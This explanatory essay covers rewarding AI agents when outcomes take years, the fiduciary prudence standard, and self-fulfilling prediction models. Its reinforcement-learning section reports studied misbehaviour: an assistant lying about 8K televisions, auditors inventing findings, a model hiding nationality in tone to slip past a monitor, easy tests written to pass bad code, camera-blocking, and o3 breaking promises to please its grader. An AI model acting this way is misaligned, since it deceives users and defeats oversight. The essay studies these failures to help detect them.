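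## What agents learn when rewarded before the outcome is known

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can teach them to hide their doubts, and training an AI agent by *reinforcement learning* carries a similar risk. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, and a person or program (the *grader*) gives each attempt a score (the *reward*). The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and repeats the process.

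Each adjustment to an agent during training needs new rewards. If a developer rewarded a hiring agent for how its hires were doing after two years, and waited for the results before each adjustment, 100 adjustments would take 200 years. Developers therefore reward something they can measure now, and the agent learns to produce that.

The agent also picks up habits that merely tend to accompany a high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that shows in the answer itself,

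ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over all the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which an adjustment multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose 20% of a hiring agent's reports flatter the manager who reads them, and one adjustment makes those reports 10% more likely, raising their share to 22%. If each later adjustment multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor as the first, the share reaches about 74% after 20 adjustments, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

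Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, but only correct answers earned a reward. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a weak model could raise its score by trusting the hints.

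### Rewarding immediate approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, rewards an answer according to how much an evaluator likes it at the time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse. In one example, the customer wanted an 8K television, and the assistant claimed that two of the models had 8K resolution when none did.

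The customer's rating at the end of the chat depends on how good they expect the purchase to be, and the assistant can raise that expectation by lying. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the agent influences the person doing the measuring.

More recently, Rosu and Wang (2026) at Anthropic trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, one of them based on how concerning its findings were. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and some of the models had nothing to find, so that false alarms were penalised.

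### Showing the evaluator a simulated future

Liang and colleagues address this problem with reinforcement learning from *hindsight simulation*. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, as before. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution, and the evaluator gives a rating only after this simulation. The reward arrives almost as quickly as immediate approval.

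The difference lies in whose beliefs the rating depends on:

immediate approval = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the chat

hindsight approval = expected benefit, given what the simulator takes to be true

The assistant can change the customer's beliefs, but the chat isn't an input to the simulator. Misleading the customer therefore earns no reward unless it leads to a purchase that turns out well in the simulation.

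Liang and colleagues tested both assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. The researchers scored the benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
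| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not indicate which assistant was better. But a language model rated the assistants during training, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with human evaluators.

The shopping task was also easy to simulate, because the television either had 8K resolution or didn't when it was sold. Simulating a new employee's next two years requires predicting what will happen. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is tolerable because the assistant can't influence its errors. But an agent can exploit errors it can't influence. If the simulator wrongly assumes that graduates of one university never quit, a hiring agent will learn to recommend those graduates.

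### Training on questions that have already resolved

A developer can use real outcomes without waiting by going back to old questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later on 100,000 automatically generated ones as well. For each Polymarket question, they picked a date before it was due to close and showed the model only earlier headlines. The model gave a probability p, and the reward was

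R = −(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average of (p − y)² is the *Brier score*, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always saying 50%.

On 1,265 later questions, the model's score improved from 0.215 before training to 0.190 after it (lower is better). OpenAI's o1, a much larger model and a leading one at the time, scored 0.202. The market scored 0.151, much better than any of the models.

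This reward favours honest probabilities, but a standard training algorithm can undo that by dividing the rewards for each question by their spread. If an event has a 90% chance, forecasting 90% gives an average Brier score of 0.09 and forecasting 100% gives 0.10, where lower is better. The 100% forecast does better by 0.01 when the event happens and worse by 0.19 when it doesn't. The division makes these two gaps equally large, so the 100% forecast earns more reward on average because it does better nine times out of ten. With this algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 8% were, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.

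They also used each question only once, because a model that saw it again would start to memorise what had happened. Questions that resolve early can also bias a model. By 2026, a question about whether a company will fail before 2030 can have resolved only if the company has already failed. A model trained on resolved questions could therefore learn that companies usually fail. Turtel and colleagues excluded these early-resolving questions from their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

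*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on questions that nobody can answer yet, so it can't have memorised the answers. Every evening, the system collects questions that should resolve the next day and stores the model's forecasts. It then updates the model using the outcomes, though some are still missing the following evening. This trains the model to forecast only a day ahead, and the skill may not transfer to a two-year supplier contract.

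Forecasting also differs from deciding because a decision can determine which outcomes are observed. Everyone learns who won an election whatever the model predicted, but a firm that trains an agent on its old hiring records has outcomes only for the people it hired.

### Rewarding each step on its own

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, suggest removing late outcomes from the reward altogether. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training and MONA choose each step to maximise different things:

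ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be, and the overseer must give it without seeing what the step leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues had a model rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. They rigged the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to make its decision. The monitor caught almost none of this. MONA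 did not reward the rewriting step for a good decision in the second step, so the model had no reason to hide nationality in the text. It scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

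MONA prevents only schemes that take more than one step. A flattering answer is a single step, so an overseer who enjoys it will still reward it. Hindsight simulation is meant to fix that problem, but it can bring back the schemes that MONA prevents. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the loan decision, the hidden code returned. They warn that a prediction market could have the same effect, because traders who noticed the code would correctly forecast a high reward.

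MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that only outcomes would reveal. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Similarly, a hiring agent might discover that an apparently pointless interview question identifies excellent engineers. Under MONA, it would drop the question unless it could explain to the overseer why it works.

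This drawback matters less than it seems when outcomes take two years to arrive, because a developer can't run ordinary training on fresh outcomes anyway. The more serious problem is that the agent can learn only what its overseer considers sensible. In Si and colleagues' study, expert reviewers' first scores hardly predicted which research ideas would do well, and an agent trained on such scores would learn the reviewers' errors.

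Developers can compromise by letting the agent learn from a limited number of later steps. In one simple simulation, an agent had to push a box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent performed better when it looked further ahead, but when it looked far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera, push in both available boxes and collect the reward twice. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

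### Models that side with their grader

An agent could learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, which is a more general strategy than flattery or easy tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that does what they intend.

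To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy further on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

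| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, because in the right-hand column the leadership wanted the task finished. The late version acted honestly 91% of the time when it believed honesty would earn a reward, so if a principal had tested it while it believed this, the results would have been very misleading.

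The same tendency appeared in trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over users, leadership or the law grew during training, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. All these versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make every model seek reward, and nobody has yet shown which differences between the two training runs matter.

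The variety of the training tasks may affect whether agents learn to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 adjustments are spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind has 20 chances to grow, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards has all 1,000. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

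This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for narrow shortcuts. A model that has learned to trust users' hints, for example, will lose reward on tasks where the hints are bad, whereas a competent reward-seeker will adapt to each new grader and lose nothing.

### What a good early score is worth

This weakens the case for trusting an agent on its early scores. Suppose half of hiring agents are good, and a good one passes an early test 80% of the time while a bad one passes 20% of the time. An agent that passes has an 80% chance of being good. If developers train every agent on that test, and good ones then pass 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, an agent that passes has only a 54% chance of being good. The principal sees a pass in both cases, so it has to ask the developer what the training rewarded.

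A principal can instead judge the agent on something not used in training, but a reward-seeking agent may work out the new measure and aim for that too. Gaming the measure is harder if it is a fact the agent can't easily influence, such as whether a supplier's parts arrived on time.

The principal can also test for reward-seeking directly by giving an agent the same applicants several times and changing only the stated grading method. If the agent changes its choices to suit the grading and ignores what the principal has said it wants, that suggests reward-seeking. If the choices stay the same, the principal learns less, because the agent may have noticed the test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised such a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

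## Judging the care taken: the prudence standard in fiduciary law

When an outcome is years away and an agent's early scores may mostly reflect its training, a principal can still examine how carefully the decision was made. Trustees and pension managers have long been held to this kind of standard. They are *fiduciaries*, people who manage money or property for others and owe them a legal duty of care and loyalty. Many of their choices take decades to prove good or bad, so US courts judge those choices by the investigation behind them, not by how the investment later performed.

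### Why a bad result makes a decision look worse

People find it hard to judge a decision this way once they know how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated two versions of the case with identical odds. The decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, the average gap was 0.70 points.

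This tendency is called *outcome bias*, and knowing about it doesn't seem to reduce it much. Of eight students questioned afterwards, seven said outcomes should not count, and those seven still showed the bias. All four who believed they had ignored the outcomes showed it too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case, and found the same bias.

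Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments tested willingness to delegate. Students read about a classmate who twice chose which deck to draw a card from, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck, lost, sensibly switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the classmate drew a red card from the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again. The second classmate's decision was slightly worse, because a red card was a reason to stay with the unknown deck. But 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them, and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

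A principal who reviews an AI agent after a bad result could easily make the same mistake, which is to hold a single result against a decision when the reviewer already has all the information the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey accept two uses of outcomes. If the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect carelessness. Results from a series of similar decisions can also show that the assumed odds were wrong.

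The law has another reason to judge conduct. Suppose a trustee earns $5,000 a year for managing $1 million. If the investments fall by 20%, the trust loses $200,000, which is forty years of fees. A trustee who had to repay such losses would refuse the job or keep everything in government debt, and the beneficiaries would probably end up poorer.

### What the US rules require

Most US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law for trustees. Under section 8, a trustee's compliance is judged by the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision, "and not by hindsight". The official comment adds that "Trustees are not insurers" (printed with Colorado's version in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-108*).

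Section 9 deals with delegation, which older trust law discouraged. The version in *Texas Property Code Chapter 117* lets a trustee delegate investment decisions but requires "reasonable care, skill, and caution" in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of its work, and periodically reviewing that work. A trustee who does all this is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions, as Palkowski explains in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*. The agent also owes a duty of reasonable care.

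The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law, covers private employers' retirement plans. Section 404(a)(1)(B) requires fiduciaries to be as careful, skilful and diligent as a prudent person with relevant knowledge would be "under the circumstances then prevailing". The words "then prevailing" have much the same effect as section 8.

The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a proposed regulation, collects the main cases. In *In re Unisys* (1996), a federal appeals court asked whether the fiduciary had used appropriate methods to investigate an investment, and disregarded how the investment performed. Another court wrote that the duty requires "prudence, not prescience". Results still affect what a fiduciary has to pay. A claim for losses requires both a breach and a loss, and in the Department's view,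 the plaintiffs must prove that the breach caused the loss.

Results also matter once they are known, because fiduciaries have to keep monitoring what they chose. The employees in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015) sued in 2007 over investment funds, some of which their plan had added in 1999. ERISA allows at most six years to sue over most breaches, so it was too late to challenge the 1999 choice. But the Supreme Court held that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, and that employees could sue over any failure to do so in the six years before the suit. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the Court added that offering good options doesn't excuse fiduciaries for including bad ones. It also told courts to respect "the range of reasonable judgments a fiduciary may make".

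The duty to monitor greatly limits how much the ban on hindsight protects a principal with a long feedback lag. Each review is a new decision, and by then the known facts include any results that have come in. If a firm appoints an agent in 2027 and sees poor outcomes in 2028, those outcomes are weak evidence of whether the appointment was prudent, but they count heavily against a decision to keep the agent.

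Judging poor results also requires a fair comparison. In *Anderson v. Intel*, former employees complained that their retirement funds, which held hedge funds and private equity, had underperformed. The question is whether such a complaint must name a "meaningful benchmark", which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine ERISA Pleading Standards* (2026) describes as an appropriate comparison investment. The Supreme Court heard the case in October 2026, and most signs favoured Intel, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*.

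### The Labor Department's rule in late 2026

The proposed regulation, published in March 2026, would turn much of this case law into a *safe harbour*, a set of steps that protects anyone who follows them. It would apply to fiduciaries who choose the investments offered in a retirement plan such as a 401(k). To qualify, they would have to consider six factors: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The Department of Labor argues that courts should then presume they acted prudently, but it claims only persuasive authority for this view, so a court could disagree.

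A final version reached the White House for review on November 5, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans Reached…* (2026). The text was still not public four days later, so it was unclear whether it kept all six factors. A second proposal, dated November 23, would stop fiduciaries from using environmental or social goals to break ties between investments, according to Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026).

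Manifest's *From Prudence and Loyalty to Maximum Discretion* (2026) argues that the Department's March proposal changes the limits of fiduciaries' discretion, though the Department calls it a clarification.

### A worked file for an AI agent

Neither the Prudent Investor Act nor ERISA covers a firm that uses an agent to pick suppliers or staff, but the firm can keep the same kind of file. The example here is a trust because the legal standard applies directly to trusts. Suppose a trustee manages $3 million for two children and appoints an AI agent in March 2027 to choose investment funds.

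| Question | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| What did the trustee investigate beforehand? | The vendor's live results, and how many strategies it had tried before picking this one; a test on 30 invented cases, including a market crash; whether the vendor earns commission on the funds that the agent picks |
| What were the alternatives? | An index fund at $1,500 a year, the agent at $9,000 and a human adviser at $24,000, with the trustee's reasons for choosing the agent |
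| What limits apply? | No borrowing; no more than 10% of the trust in any one fund; a year of school fees in cash; the trustee's approval for trades above $100,000 |
| What does the agent record at each decision? | The time, the model version, the information it had, the options it rejected, its reasons, and its estimate of the chance that the purchase will beat the index fund over the next year |
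| Who reviews it, and when? | The trustee checks the limits every month and ten decisions in depth every quarter, and decides every March whether to keep the agent; a new model version triggers an extra review |

There is a precedent for using invented cases. In a 1996 letter about derivatives, which can also be hard to understand, the Labor Department told fiduciaries to get enough information to understand an investment before buying it, including, where appropriate, simulations of how it would perform in different market conditions. A 2020 letter added that fiduciaries should consider whether they have the skills to judge a complex product or need professional help. A trustee who can't understand the vendor's test results should probably hire an expert to interpret them.

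Bloomberg Government's *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?* similarly suggests asking whether a vendor's system is "explainable, auditable, and appropriately bounded", as well as whether the vendor is competent and fairly priced. Fiduciaries who hire a human adviser still need to ask such questions, because the adviser may be using AI too. Tracz (2026) argues in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* that finding out whether the adviser uses AI is part of the care a trustee owes.

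The comparison with alternatives is easy to skip, but it can reveal that the agent isn't worth hiring. This agent costs $7,500 a year more than the index fund. If the trustee can't say what the extra money buys, a reader can tell from the file, before the agent makes any trades, that the appointment was a poor decision.

If markets fall and the trust loses 11%, or $330,000, in the first year, a trustee who did everything in the table has probably not committed a breach. But suppose that in June the agent put $450,000 into one fund, $150,000 over the limit, and the trustee skipped the monthly checks and never noticed. If that fund fell by 40%, the excess cost the trust $60,000, and a court might well order the trustee to repay about that much. The other $270,000 would still count as bad luck. The process standard reduces the role of luck but doesn't eliminate it, since an equally careless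 trustee would have had no loss to repay if the fund had risen by 40%.

### Whether software can be an agent

Section 9 does not define "agent". Palkowski argues that software can probably be one, because courts applying the section have looked at how the trustee selected and supervised the agent, and no statute appears to exclude AI. But the same article calls AI "a delegated tool", and the two descriptions have different consequences.

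If the software is an agent, a trustee who chose and supervised it properly is not liable for its decisions. But software has no money and can't be sued, so the children in the example might have no one to recover their losses from. If the software is a tool, every purchase is the trustee's own decision, and the trustee may have to show that they took care over each one, as well as in choosing the software. With 200 decisions a week, a trustee who spent a 40-hour week on nothing else would have 12 minutes for each.

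General agency law supports treating an AI agent as a tool. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, requires an agent to be a person and treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that an AI agent's behaviour depends on a chain of companies, including the model's developer, the application's builder and the suppliers of data. None of them alone fits the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of them.

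A more workable reading is that the agent under section 9 is the company that runs the software for the trustee, and the software is that company's tool. Someone with a legal duty, and usually the money to pay damages, is then answerable for mistakes. Marks (2026) similarly argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that when people rely on an AI system as they would on a fiduciary, whoever deploys it owes them a fiduciary's duties and should not be able to escape those duties through standard terms of service. Courts have not settled the matter. A trustee should therefore read the vendor's contract before relying on section 9, because a vendor that disclaims all responsibility for what the software does has hardly accepted the role of an agent.

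Few scholars would go as far as making AI the trustee. Lloyd Brown (2025) of Swansea University rejects the idea because a trustee's duties limit what AI can do in that role.

Regulators have mostly pointed to existing duties. In December 2024, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets, advised firms that the same rules apply whether they build an AI tool or buy it. David Tracey, a lawyer who represents employees in suits against retirement plans, told the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR that there is "no blanket prohibition on using AI", but that some uses are imprudent.

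### When the file looks good and the decision isn't

The agent's written reasons may not be the actual reasons for its choice. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, someone who read only the model's descriptions of applicants' finances would have missed that the tone of those descriptions encoded the applicants' nationality.

The reasons people give are unreliable too. Baron and Hershey's students denied using outcomes that had clearly influenced them. With software, however, a reviewer can rerun the decision with one fact changed. Suppose the agent rejects a fund and cites its 0.9% fee. The reviewer changes the fee to 0.1% and reruns the decision 20 times. If the agent still rejects the fund 19 times, the fee was not the deciding reason. This works only if the trustee has kept the inputs and can still use the same model version, and only for facts the reviewer thinks of changing.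 The agent may also recognise that it is being tested.

Paperwork can also take the place of care. A forty-page analysis used to be some evidence of work, because somebody had to spend days writing it. An AI agent can produce one in a minute, even after it has made its choice. A safe harbour may make this worse by rewarding complete documentation. HedgeCo.Net expects the Labor Department's rule to shift the debate from whether plans may offer private assets to how they document fees, liquidity and valuation. Human review can be just as weak as evidence of care. Family Wealth Report warns that the human in the loop becomes "a legal fiction" when an AI system adjusts a portfolio faster than anyone can follow.

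A principal can look for evidence that is harder to produce without real care. One sign is whether reviews have ever changed anything. A better test is to mix 20 recommendations with known flaws into the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches only two is checking very little, even if the file looks good. This test doesn't depend on outcomes, so the principal can run it in the agent's first month.

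The hardest problem is that a careful process can be reliably wrong. Before the trial of the arrhythmia drugs, a cardiologist could have defended every prescription by the standards of the time. An example from trust law is the prudent man rule, which a Massachusetts court laid down in 1830 and which dominated for more than 160 years. Courts applying it judged each investment separately and expected trustees to avoid speculation. Palkowski describes how inflation from the 1970s onward exposed the weakness of sacrificing growth to protect a trust's value in dollars. A trustee could have followed the rule perfectly, kept a trust at exactly $100,000 through ten years of 7% inflation, and lost about half its purchasing power.

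ERISA measures care against what a prudent person in a similar role would do. If most trustees use the same model with the same blind spot, each will look prudent compared with the others, even when they have all made the same mistake.

The usual reply is that outcomes, though a poor guide to any single decision, should correct the process over time. Research on people gives this some support. Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, having to justify how you reached a judgement, from *outcome accountability*, having to answer for how it turned out. Earlier studies had suggested that outcome accountability tends to make judgement worse. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares the two in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy did better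 than those who had to justify their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge with others. Combining the two improved accuracy compared with process accountability alone, and knowledge sharing compared with outcome accountability alone.

The forecasters could learn from their results because many questions resolved during the tournament. With a two-year lag, a principal has no results at first, so they have to begin by judging the process and give results more weight as they come in. Fear of a lawsuit may also make a human adviser take more care, but an AI agent has nothing to lose from one, so any pressure to be careful has to fall on the trustee and the vendor.

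This is why the worked file includes a probability for every purchase. Suppose the agent gave each of 100 purchases a 65% chance of beating the index fund over a year, and by March 2029 only 45 have done so. If the outcomes were independent, bad luck would almost never produce such a gap. One bad year for a particular kind of fund could explain part of it, so the trustee would need to check whether the failures cluster. If they don't, the agent's estimates are badly wrong, even if every entry in the file is in order. Keeping the agent on the same terms for another year would then be hard to defend as prudent.

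## When an agent's decisions change the outcomes used to judge it

The trustee can compare the agent's 65% estimates with what the funds later earned because a $3 million trust is too small to move a fund's price. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible in hiring, lending or medicine. If a hiring agent gives a new employee a low score and the manager then spends less time training them, the employee may fail because of the score. The manager then cannot tell from the outcome two years later whether the agent was right. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, and that change is a *performative effect*. The effect can make a prediction come true (*self-fulfilling*) or make it false (*self-defeating*).

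Two measures of a predictive model matter here. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case, one in which the event happened, has a higher score than a random negative case, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A model is *calibrated* if the event happens in 30% of the cases to which it assigns a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same.

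### A harmful model with a rising AUROC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it helps.

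Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind (the figures are invented):

| Policy | Slow-growing tumour: alive after six months | Fast-growing tumour: alive after six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

With only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of non-survivors with the lower score. It was (70/120 + 50/80)/2, or 0.60, before the change and (70/100 + 70/100)/2, or 0.70, afterwards. The model looks better after the change even though twenty more people died within six months.

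The example is realistic in that doctors already have scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. This shows that hospitals make decisions in this way, but not that those scores do harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simple setting with two groups of patients. The old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the event, and the mix of patients stays the same. They prove that AUROC will stay the same or rise if the treatment never lowers the chance of the event in either group, and that the new policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that the treatment harms. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so testing the model at ten other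 hospitals beforehand would not have protected these patients.

Only one group's treatment changes, so a rise in AUROC means that this group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's. Whether that is good depends on which group it was:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
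| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found cases where a model did harm even though treatment effects weren't extreme. In some of these cases, AUROC rose by more than 0.1. They offer the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, not for monitoring one. It also doesn't cover hospitals that used to treat only some patients, which is the usual situation.

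In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But the hospital could easily conclude that the model had been too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would predict 30%, fit the new data perfectly and support the same harmful policy.

A second theorem concerns models that are calibrated both before and after deployment. For each group of patients,

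change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment

If the model's figure was right both times, the outcome rate did not change, so one of the two factors on the right must be zero. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment does not affect the predicted outcome. A decision can still have other benefits, so Van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

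Both measures leave out the treatment's effect, which the decision depends on. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs a case in which a perfectly calibrated prediction leads someone to reject a treatment that works, because they misjudge how much of it past patients received. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that when a model's flags decide whom a service contacts, choosing the model with the best AUROC is not the best way to help people.

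### A useful warning that looks wrong

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, also hypothetical. A model warns that a patient with an infection will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall that low. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will count the warning as a false alarm.

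Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have had an emergency without a warning, which gives the model an AUROC of 0.70. If treatment cuts the 40 to 15, AUROC falls to 0.56. If treatment cuts the 40 to 5, AUROC falls to 0.41, which is below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, even though the model's warnings helped prevent 35 emergencies.

A falling AUROC can also mean that the model works badly in a new hospital, and the score alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this ambiguity about a widely used sepsis model that performed poorly. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If clinicians nearly always ignored the warnings, the warnings can't have prevented much, and the model is probably poor.

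A principal can sometimes avoid this problem by judging the agent on a different outcome. If an agent warns that a supplier will run short of steel and the firm buys extra stock, the factory may keep running whether or not the warning was correct. The firm can better test the warning by checking whether the supplier ran short, as long as the firm's own purchase was too small to cause the shortage.

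### Retraining on outcomes that the score has changed

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining on recent data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this *naive updating* when the developers ignore how the old score affected those data. In one of the paper's examples, patients get a higher score if they take a certain drug, because it raises their risk of an emergency admission to hospital. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug. The developers then retrain the score on patients' original prescriptions and later admissions. In those data the drug looks much safer than it is, so the new score gives doctors less reason to stop it.

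*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates where repeated updates can end up, using QRISK3, a British score for the risk of heart attack and stroke. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A score of 30% leads doctors to give half the full treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The score is "stable" because retraining on such patients gives 30% again. But the patient gets milder treatment than a 50% risk would justify, and stays at 30% even if full treatment is cheap.

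These figures imply a simple rule for each update:

next score = 50% − ⅔ × current score

The first score is 50%, so doctors treat heavily and the risk falls to 17%. The second score is therefore 17%, doctors treat less, and the risk rises to 39%. The scores after 39% are 24%, 34% and 27%, slowly approaching 30%. Each update needs a new set of outcomes, so with a two-year lag the score would take 16 years to get within one percentage point of 30%. For two of those years, doctors would see a score of 17% for someone whose untreated risk is 50%.

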